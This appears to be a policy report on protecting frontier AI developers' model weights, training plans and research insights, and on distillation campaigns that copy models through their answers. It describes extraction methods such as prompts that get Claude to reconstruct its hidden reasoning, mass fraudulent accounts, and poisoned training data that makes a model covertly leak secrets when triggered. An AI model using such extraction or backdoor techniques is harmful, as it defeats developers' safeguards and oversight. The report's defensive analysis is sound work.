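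RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the American standards institute NIST. The catalogue's entries are templates. For example, one requires an organisation to "enforce dual authorization" for certain commands and leaves a blank for it to list them. Filling in the blanks for AI weights saves each company from inventing its own scheme and gives auditors something definite to check. Thiergart and colleagues built the SL5 draft on the same catalogue, so work towards the lower level shouldn't be wasted if a company later aims higher.

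RAND designed the 262 controls so that a company could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. That is quick for so many changes, but it fits the estimate by Gekker and colleagues that developers could reach SL3 in about a year. The two estimates aren't independent, because several of RAND's researchers worked on the second paper. Both imply that developers in general still had months of work left in the summer of 2026.

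### The SL5 draft

The SL5 draft is for a company that expects a state to make stealing its weights a top priority. The draft caps the bandwidth of each weight enclave, but most of its requirements concern people, buildings and suppliers.

The network where the company trains and uses its best models has no outside connections, but it can still span several sites, including city offices. This matters because leading engineers don't want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre, as Thiergart noted in 2025. Encrypted lines join the sites, and each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

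The buildings follow an applicable part of Intelligence Community Directive 705, the American rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed shell, with no windows unless a safety code requires one. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that prevent anyone from slipping in behind them. They can't bring in phones or other wireless devices, and the rooms contain no cameras or microphones for video calls. Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the racks that hold the weights need shielding that cuts those signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power.

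Thiergart and colleagues sort all staff into five sensitivity levels. Employees at every level fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. The company screens them again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they also give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and their references. The fifth level is for weight custodians, who accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Only custodians may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two must enter together. At least one custodian must approve any operation on the weights.

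An attacker can also tamper with equipment before it arrives. The draft requires the company to keep an inventory of suppliers, pass its security rules down to their subcontractors, and inspect critical parts, with X-rays where useful. The company must also test a sample of AI chips to check that features such as memory isolation work. An adversary could plant text or code in training data that changes how a model behaves, so the company must keep new data in a separate area until software has screened it and people have reviewed anything suspicious.

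The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put this level of security in place within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 mainly covers measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that several of these may not work. They don't know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, and they say the best available screening cannot reliably catch data planted by a sophisticated adversary. They also ask how to screen foreign employees to an equal standard and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they want.

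The company's own security chief would certify that its buildings meet the standard, a job that an official does for intelligence agencies. A security chief whose employer is racing to train its next model has an obvious reason to be lenient, so this question, which they also leave open in an appendix, deserves more attention.

### What developers claim and what outsiders can confirm

Anthropic publicly reports using egress limits and two-party controls, among other measures, under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3 in how it treats insiders. SL3 should stop a disgruntled employee, while ASL-3's scope excludes insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights.

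OpenAI put stricter security requirements on its Astra model in August 2026 and paused internal work that did not meet them. It had earlier called for chip makers to extend confidential computing to AI chips. According to Gekker and colleagues, OpenAI is working with Microsoft to bring confidential computing to the machines that serve its models, and Anthropic is doing the same with Amazon.

Gekker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for confidential computing for its highest-risk models. That plan covers only models above a threshold and doesn't reveal what protects current ones. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, found that DeepMind's 2025 policy called for only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level would not stop a crime syndicate or an insider.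 He also found that OpenAI's 2025 policy included no commitment to concrete security measures for a model that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, appear to have published no answer to Representative Khanna's questions about their defences.

All of these are the companies' own statements or outsiders' readings of them. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but according to its acknowledgements, contributors don't necessarily endorse it, and their contributions aren't evidence that either company meets the standard. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with some much further behind. She presented this as her own estimate because no public source gives these levels, and it is now well over a year old.

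A proper audit would settle more, but the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked audit methods for AI companies seventh in importance, which suggests that good ones are still missing. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI developers, and two of those three own part of it. The paper discloses this, and the case for outside checks doesn't depend on their word, because customers and legislators currently have little besides the developer's own description to go on.

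### Do cloud providers' staff count as insiders?

Amazon and Google data centres run Anthropic's Claude models, and in late 2025 Anthropic announced that Microsoft's would too. A critic outside the company argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own ASL-3 standard, in which Anthropic promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The three cloud providers also compete with Anthropic in AI. The critic argued that an espionage team at one of them could get unlimited physical access to the machines that hold Claude's weights if a senior executive backed it, and that a competent team could then extract the weights.

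An Anthropic security executive replied that the company applies ASL-3 everywhere it runs its models, with no exception for cloud providers. Anthropic also pointed to a May 2025 amendment that excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. It defines them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Another employee argued that security specialists commonly count anyone with authorised access as an insider, whoever employs them.

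The critic objected that few readers would take "insider" to include a rival's employees. The critic had assumed that the exclusion covered perhaps 50 to 100 people, and thought the wider reading might cover 2,000 to 3,000. The number matters because if each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping a thief, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10 per cent among 100 people and 86 per cent among 2,000.

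The Anthropic employee then clarified that he had meant to exclude only people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and he doubted that thousands of people at the cloud providers had it. The standard therefore covered provider staff who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them. He added that he didn't make that judgement himself and didn't know every detail of how the company had checked its partners.

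This reply is better for Anthropic's customers than the claim that such staff are out of scope, but it needs stronger evidence. Amazon has some: its Nitro servers give its operators no way to log in to a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap in that claim. An executive therefore probably couldn't just walk up to a server and copy the weights. However, a login restriction does not stop a team from opening the machine and attaching probes, and the AI chip's memory holds the weights unencrypted.

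Even the critic agreed that a cloud provider was unlikely to try to steal the weights, since a company caught stealing from its own customer would risk prosecution and the loss of every other customer's trust. But Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment covers certain kinds of attacker regardless of how likely they are to attack. Anthropic's employee said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. The company's Risk Report of February 2026 still excluded insiders who could get access to systems that process the weights, the wording that had caused the dispute.

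### Can a company stop a top-priority state operation?

An attacker needs only one route to work, so the defender has to protect them all. If each of RAND's 38 attack vectors independently had a 2 per cent chance of working against a well-defended company, the chance that at least one worked would be 54 per cent. Real defences are layered, so one success may not be enough to get the weights, but a state can spend years trying and combine several routes. It can also search for flaws in a leading developer's code, which Nevo notes can run to billions of lines.

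People are probably harder to secure than code. A state can bribe an engineer, threaten relatives who live within its reach, or train a candidate to apply for a job. The company can interview people and check public records, but it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's meetings with foreign agents. Government rules for secret work are hard to copy. Thiergart argued in her talk that official clearances take too long for the industry, that companies depend on many foreign engineers they couldn't replace, and that restricting information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much.

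Companies also have too little reason to pay for this level of protection. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime. The company loses nothing in peacetime, but the whole country is at risk. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that don't. RAND had already judged in a 2024 study that adequate security could require investment well beyond what developers were on course to make.

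These problems make the 2028 or 2029 target look optimistic. Gekker and colleagues think that private investment could get developers to SL4 in two to three years, but that SL5 would take at least five and need active support from national security agencies. Five years from July 2026 is 2031. The Task Force aims for the ability to switch on SL5, which is easier than operating under it, but even that requires chips that do not yet exist. A date of 2031 or later seems more realistic unless chip makers are already building in the features the draft asks for.

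Nevo proposes a national effort led from the White House. He wants agencies to spend two to three years developing the tools for SL5, without necessarily requiring anyone to use them yet. The work would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared security services. For example, the defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove mathematically that critical parts behave as intended. Other agencies would help chip makers adopt anti-tamper technology, some of which the government has so far kept to itself.

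The most expensive part is a secure data centre. The government would begin with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. These would serve government users and could house a model if its developer found after training that it was too dangerous to keep elsewhere. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories.

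Nevo also wants the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every three months by attacking them, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and the login details of real employees. A commercial testing firm can't imitate all of this. Without such tests, a company that claims to withstand a top-priority state operation can list its security measures but offer very little evidence that they would work.

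The table divides the work, based on the three proposals by Nevo, Gekker and colleagues, and Thiergart and colleagues.

| Part of the defence | What a developer can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Network and software | Cut outside connections, run only signed code near the weights, require two approvals | Little, though government-grade encryption devices may be stronger than commercial ones |
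| Staff | Interview, screen and monitor employees | Access to government vetting, warnings about foreign recruitment, perhaps new law |
| Buildings | Build to the published intelligence-agency rules | Independent accreditation, and possibly protected government sites |
| Chips | State its requirements early and test samples | Chip makers willing to design the features in, and government anti-tamper technology |
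| Testing | Hire commercial attack teams | State agencies that can attack as a foreign state would |

A company can take most of the measures in the first row now. They would frustrate many attackers weaker than a top-priority state operation, and make a state's attack slower and more expensive. But no developer can credibly claim SL5 on its own today. The gap is widest for staff and testing, where governments hold the information and skills that developers lack. RAND has studied how regulators enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries to learn what a government might require of AI developers. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for stricter staff screening.

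Government help would not remove the conflict between SL5 and selling access to the public. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a developer could still serve a model at all under SL5. If not, the developer might have to keep its best model for its own research and sell access to a weaker one.

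## Copying a model through its answers

A developer can keep its weights secure and still lose part of what it paid for, because it sells the model's answers to the public. A competitor can collect those answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. This requires no break-in, because the competitor sends questions and receives replies as any customer does, though often through accounts that break the developer's rules.

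### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The copier usually begins with a student that can already write fluently, and then works through a cycle:

1. The copier chooses an ability, such as repairing faulty software, and writes thousands of prompts that call for it.
2. The copier sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers.
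3. Software or staff discard the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. The copier trains the student on the rest, with the teacher's answers as the text to predict.
5. The copier tests the student, looks for what it still does badly, and writes new prompts.

A copier can also have the teacher model grade answers, then use the grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and software reinforces the attempts that score well. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme.

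Most distillation is uncontroversial. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics routinely distil commercial models for research. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distillation.

### What a copier gets and a weight thief gets

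A developer distilling its own model can see the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. It can train the student to minimise

Σ p(w) × log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. An outside copier typically sees just the token that the service chose, and so minimises −log q(w) for that one token. Over a very large number of answers, both methods push the student in the same direction, but the copier needs far more data. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60 per cent, a developer can read that number off at once. A copier would have to put the same question about 370 times to estimate it to within five percentage points.

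The student also learns mainly what the distiller asks about, whereas a thief who takes the weights gets every ability of the original, including ones that nobody has tested. The distiller also needs a base model, chips to train it and engineers who know how. But the distiller doesn't have to move terabytes out of a guarded building, and can make the student smaller and cheaper to run than the teacher.

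Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is plausible because a copier has little reason to collect refusals. But if the original model refuses to help design a weapon, the copier gets no weapon design to train on. General skills such as programming carry over much more easily, and those skills make a model useful for hacking.

### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

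Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning may run to thousands of tokens, and a student model can learn from each of them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) similarly explains that reasoning is attractive to copy because it teaches a student a method as well as facts.

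The difference is greatest for problems that the student can barely solve. Suppose it succeeds once in 1,000 tries. If the copier has only the correct answer, software can mark the student's attempts, but the student will need about 1,000 of them to produce one correct solution to learn from. The teacher's worked solution gives it one immediately.

For this reason, developers often hide the full reasoning, and copiers try to recover it. Anthropic found prompts from DeepSeek that gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the step-by-step reasoning that led there. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. An explanation that a model writes afterwards may differ from its original reasoning, but it can still be useful for training another model.

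### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer who uses Claude heavily could easily reach. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of the same practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

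On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published the fullest official account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies and alleged that together they had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The table compares these claims with Anthropic's earlier counts.

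| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the three agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o for Kimi K2 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve the reasoning and coding of M2 |
| Alibaba | No figure | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its own models in late 2025 |
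| StepFun | No figure | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve Step 4's coding and multi-step work |
| Z.AI | No figure | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 |

Anthropic said it made its attributions by matching network addresses and request metadata, and by tracing accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

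The agencies described the companies' alleged methods in more detail than the evidence for them. They allege that the companies bought access from grey-market resellers, spread requests over pools of premium accounts, stripped out identifying data and switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one. They also assert that the Chinese government was likely aware, which is a much weaker charge than directing the activity. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction.

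Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and R1 came out in early 2025. But their list of source models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot would not have needed a false account to use it. These mistakes don't clear the companies, but they make the lists less reliable as evidence of which models were trained on which others' answers.

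Neither Anthropic's post nor SecureWorld's article includes a reply from the accused companies or from Beijing, and outsiders can't examine the account records. The public case that large-scale copying took place therefore rests on one side's statements. It is still fairly strong, because Anthropic described specific behaviour and says that other companies saw the same actors on their own systems.

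### What the defences cost honest users

The agencies asked American developers to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share warnings with one another. Developers also check users' identities and hide their models' reasoning. Each of these measures affects some people who aren't copying anything.

Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. These routes also serve students, independent researchers and founders of new companies, who are the least likely to have a large employer to vouch for them. Lawfare reports that determined resellers get round the checks with false or borrowed identities. Their customers in China include professors, students and hobbyists, according to ChinaTalk's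 *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens*. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so shutting down the resellers would cut off these people along with the copiers.

AI companies try to detect copying by looking for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs the agencies recommend watching for, including nonstop use, new subscriptions that immediately reach maximum usage, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. A company that runs automated software tests overnight would show some of the same signs.

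Copiers are rare among customers, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 24,000 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to copiers. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the copiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 22,800 copiers and almost 100,000 honest customers. About four out of five flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. Looking at clusters of accounts rather than single ones should reduce the errors, but a developer should still have a person review each case before closing an account.

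The agencies prefer to leave suspected copiers connected and give them less useful answers. A developer can shorten the reasoning, vary the style, or switch the account to a weaker model. The change must stay secret, because a copier who knew of it would move to another account. The agencies would make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators, who should be told. But the developer has to identify them first, and a doctoral student running a large benchmark may look just like a copier. If her account were switched, she could unknowingly publish the weaker model's results as the stronger model's.

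This measure may also be least effective against the best-organised copiers. The agencies report that the campaigns include quality checks to detect countermeasures. Ordinary customers don't run these checks, so a sophisticated copier might notice a downgrade that they would miss. Anthropic has promised safeguards that make answers worse for copiers but not for legitimate customers, but it hasn't shown that this is possible.

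Hiding a model's reasoning, or showing only a summary, withholds the material most useful to copiers. The developer doesn't have to identify them, but the restriction therefore affects every customer. Programmers can no longer see where the model went wrong, and researchers can't check its reasoning for signs of deception. The protection is also incomplete, since copiers can ask the model to reconstruct its reasoning, and in October 2026 a flaw came to light in how OpenAI handled its models' reasoning.

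OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing warnings in the spring of 2026, according to The Straits Times. A copier who spreads requests over three services may look harmless to each of them, and the companies can see the full volume only by comparing what they find. Anthropic also sends technical indicators to cloud providers and the authorities. One company's mistake could lead all three to suspect an honest customer. SecureWorld points out that the agencies didn't specify who should run a wider exchange or what legal protection its members would have. An exchange would be much easier to defend if it included a right of appeal.

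### Does copying explain Chinese progress?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee concluded in their joint report of 20 November 2026 that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Anthropic takes a milder view and believes that the companies' advances depend on extraction "in significant part".

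The two committees had spent seven months on their inquiry, mainly into why Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, use Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren found the committees vague about specific security risks but praised their proposal to build up American open-weight models.

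That proposal is somewhat at odds with the complaint about copying. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees want a national programme with "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. In effect, they recommend distillation with permission. They evidently consider it a powerful way to catch up, which supports their view of what Chinese companies gained. The proposal also suggests that they object to who copies and how, rather than to the technique.

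Chan agreed in written testimony to the House China committee that the campaigns were serious, but denied that they fully explained China's progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese companies have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. In 2022, two years before the earliest campaign the agencies describe, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, found that Chinese frontier companies had, with some exceptions, openly published details of their models. This evidence is easier to check than a private log of account activity, because anyone with enough chips can test a published method.

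If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude produced 2,000 tokens, the copied text would total 32 billion tokens. A large model's first stage of training, in which it learns language and general knowledge, uses more than 10 trillion. The copied text would be about 0.3 per cent of that, far too little to replace this stage, so Chinese companies had to do the most expensive part of training themselves. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* estimates that they rarely use Chinese chips for this stage when training large models, so access to foreign chips remains a separate and important part of the explanation.

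But a small amount of well-chosen text can matter a lot later, when developers train a finished base model in coding, reasoning and the use of tools. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes this later stage as one of the best indicators of a model's final performance. It also reports that American data companies openly sell Chinese developers roughly half a billion dollars' worth of training material, including simulated workplaces where a model can practise and be graded. Human experts make much of this material, and the sales don't involve taking answers from any developer's model. The House committees put these sales and illicit copying under the same finding, which makes copying seem to have contributed more than it did.

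One case from the House report is hard to explain by copying alone. In September 2026 an American developer found that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete hacking tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, so Zhipu probably couldn't have collected its answers in bulk. Zhipu could have learned a good deal from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which the agencies say it copied, but it would still have needed considerable skill of its own to turn their answers into a model that strong.

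A direct test would train the same student model twice, once with the American answers and once without, and compare the results. Anthropic reports no such comparison, and counts of accounts and exchanges can't replace one. The evidence supports the view that copying saved Chinese companies time and money, especially in reasoning and coding, but not the agencies' stronger claim that copying is the core of what those companies do.

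### Is distillation theft?

Unlike the owner of a stolen car, a developer whose model has been copied still has the model, and it has usually been paid for the answers. It does lose some of its lead over competitors. CNAS avoids the word "theft" and defines "adversarial distillation" as copying by someone who gains unauthorised access in order to develop AI for a foreign adversary or an entity under its jurisdiction. This definition excludes an American company that does the same thing.

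According to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output (Engadget, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). If training on a rival's answers against its terms is theft when a Chinese company does it, it is also theft when a Californian company does. A customer that trains a competing model using a paid account in its own name has broken a contract, while one that opens thousands of accounts under false names has also committed a deception, whatever it uses the answers for.

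Purchased transcripts are harder to judge because the company that buys them may never have opened an account or accepted any terms. ChinaTalk reports that resellers' logs of their customers' conversations may now be traded as a commodity, with model training among the uses. A company that knows the reseller obtained the logs by fraud resembles a buyer of stolen goods, but one that buys from a broker who mixes them with lawful material may not know it has them.

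Copied abilities can also pass to other models built on the copy. Anysphere built Cursor's Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o's answers. Composer 2, an American product, may therefore have some of those copied abilities, even though Anysphere never used OpenAI's service to get them. Cursor has told the House committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models, citing geopolitical risk.

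The case least like theft is a student model trained on public web pages, many of which now contain AI-generated text. It will pick up some of the teacher model's habits, although its developer deceived nobody and broke no agreement. If this were theft, nearly all developers would be guilty of it, including those who complain about being copied. "Theft" fairly describes copying a model through fraud, or knowingly buying what was obtained that way. Other copying is more accurately called "breach of contract" or "imitation".

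### The bill on model copying

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April 2026, would require the government to identify companies in China and Russia that copy American models by improper means. The government would then have to consider sanctioning them, either through the Commerce Department's trade blacklist or under a 1977 emergency economic powers law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill without objection by late July, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). The full House does not appear to have voted on it since.

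The White House science office says existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets can't deal with copying on this scale. 何 cites critics of the bill who object that it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a developer could widen the scope of federal sanctions by changing its own terms. The critics want sanctions to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

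They also worry that the government might rely largely on AI companies' reports to compile a public list of offenders. A company could harm a competitor by reporting it, so they want a published summary of the evidence for each accusation. Both changes would strengthen the bill. With the fraud requirement, it would still cover the conduct that Anthropic described, but not ordinary research.

A separate, more modest bipartisan bill would have the standards institute NIST develop guidance on countering foreign distillation, Johnson (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The guidance would carry no penalties, but it could give developers a common standard for deciding when an account is suspicious enough to act on.

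## Protecting research methods and training plans

A useful research idea can fit in one sentence, such as an instruction to save the hardest problems for the end of training. With an egress limit of 16,000 bits per second, sending out a heavily compressed trillion-parameter model would take a year, but a 200-character sentence (1,600 bits) would take a tenth of a second. A researcher can also memorize the idea and repeat it to someone without using the network. Encryption and two-person approval don't help much either. They control who can copy a file, but researchers have to understand an idea to use it, and they still know it when they leave.

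Some of the most valuable research secrets are negative results. A developer may spend months of chip time finding out that a promising idea stops working in large models, and a rival who learns of the result saves those months.

### What a training plan contains

Developers don't publish full plans for their next models, so the table gives a simplified picture of one.

| Part | What it specifies | Who has to know it | What a rival would learn |
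|---|---|---|---|
| Data mix | The shares of web text, code, mathematics, licensed and machine-written material, and how to filter them | Data engineers, the lawyers who clear licences, and suppliers for their own share | Which abilities the developer is betting on |
| Compute | How many chips, where, and for how long | Infrastructure engineers, finance staff, the cloud provider | The rough size and cost of the model |
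| Method | The architecture, the training settings and the later training in reasoning and tool use | Researchers and the engineers who run the job | How to get a better model from the same chips |
| Schedule | When the run starts, when staff test it and when it should end | Most team leaders, and partly the chip and power suppliers | The likely launch date |

Few people need the whole plan, but one part can give away another. Suppose a technician at a cloud provider knows only that a developer has booked 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run will total about 3 × 10^26 operations. Two rules of thumb turn this into a model size. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and an efficient run uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so

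C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

where C is the number of operations and N the number of parameters. This gives about 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens of training text. The estimate is rough, because many developers use more text than the second rule suggests, and many models use only part of their weights for each token. Still, the technician has got this far without seeing a single research document.

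### How RAND's experts expect insights to leak

For their 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts answered yes or no to whether each attack vector was feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and whether a defender could counter it. The team then converted the combined answers into scores from 1 to 5. A high feasibility score therefore means that most experts thought an attack feasible, not necessarily that they thought it easy.

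The final list has 44 attack vectors, 38 carried over from the study of weights. Five of the six new ones involve listening to or watching people: former employees who share what they know, elicitation, surveillance from outside a building, recording devices hidden inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. The sixth is poisoned training data that causes a model to covertly leak secrets when a certain trigger appears.

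Elicitation means drawing information out of people who don't realise anyone is targeting them. At a conference reception, a friendly stranger might say something slightly wrong about a training method and wait for an expert to correct it. Researchers are easy targets because their profession rewards open discussion, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret.

The experts named human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as the most serious category of threat. They also thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or a former employee. A newer worry is that an internal AI coding assistant that can search a company's whole codebase may show users code they aren't allowed to open.

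The choice of experts probably influenced these results. RAND lists three specialists in human intelligence and eight in security engineering or leadership, but only one in AI research. The panel was well qualified to say how a spy would steal an idea from a laboratory, but much less qualified to judge how the defences would affect the research.

### The five insight security levels

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to its five attacker classes. The levels are cumulative and supplement RAND's protections for weights, so the table lists only some of the main measures each level introduces.

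| Level | Main additions | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests, and software that detects intrusions on important computers | Very little |
| ISL2 | Encrypted disks, access by role, sharing of sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and their own confidentiality agreements, no personal devices or removable storage, limits on copying and screenshots, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable |
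| ISL4 | Encryption that separates compartments, networks with no outside connection, two-person access, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere, false details planted to trace leaks | Severe |
| ISL5 | No one in more than one of the top compartments, government-style clearance, separate suppliers for different compartments, physically isolated buildings | Changes how the whole organisation works |

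Restrictions on employees' personal lives become substantial at ISL4. Staff must follow strict rules on international travel and company rules on social media, report their relationships, and submit publications for review. They may work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. At ISL5 they can't work on the protected insights remotely at all, and may discuss them only in approved secure places. RAND also lists travel restrictions and on-site living quarters, and says the rules should allow no exceptions, even when systems are down.

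The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly makes employees hand over their passports and no longer lets them travel freely abroad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

RAND considers ISL3 achievable for an ordinary company, since defence contractors already work under similar rules. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but argued about the highest ones. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought that soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Both sides generally accepted that strict measures were expensive and that the threat was real, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the expense.

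### OpenAI's tents

Compartmentalisation, which lets each person know only what their job requires, is the central defence RAND proposes for insights. The Manhattan Project is its best-known wartime example. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company used a version called "information tenting". Only employees selected for a project could see its code and data or discuss it with one another. One such project was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, codenamed Strawberry.

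SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive laboratories, blocked internet access from internal systems by default and took some systems off outside networks. It cites a Financial Times report that the changes sped up after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security rather than a response to any particular incident.

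Some of these measures appear in RAND's list for ISL4, but the reports don't show that OpenAI met that level or even ISL3. ISL3 calls for a programme against insider threats, and in 2025 OpenAI dismissed some of the team that did this work. Zafar reports in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that the company said it was adapting to a wider range of threats.

The tents slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, adding that OpenAI later gave more people access to just the parts they needed. Under the early tents, a person who needed one fact apparently had to learn the whole project or go without, so smaller compartments improved both security and the work.

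### A team of 200

Suppose 200 people are training a model and the developer divides them into four compartments, with ten leaders who see everything.

| Group | People | What one person could reveal | What that person couldn't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 60 | The sources and mix of the training text | Whether later training brings back material that the group removed |
| Main training run | 50 | The architecture and settings | Whether an improvement really came from new data |
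| Later training | 50 | The practice problems and how software grades them | Whether the model had already seen those problems |
| Chips and schedule | 30 | The size, cost and finishing date of the run | Whether a fault comes from the hardware or the method |
| Leaders | 10 | The whole plan | Most details, for lack of time |

Before the division, any one of the 200 people could have revealed the whole plan. Afterwards only the ten leaders could, so a spy who recruits one person at random has a 5 per cent chance of getting all of it. With four random recruits the chance rises to about 26 per cent, because one of them may be a leader or the four may come from four different compartments. A competent spy would target the leaders, so the developer should concentrate its vetting and monitoring on them.

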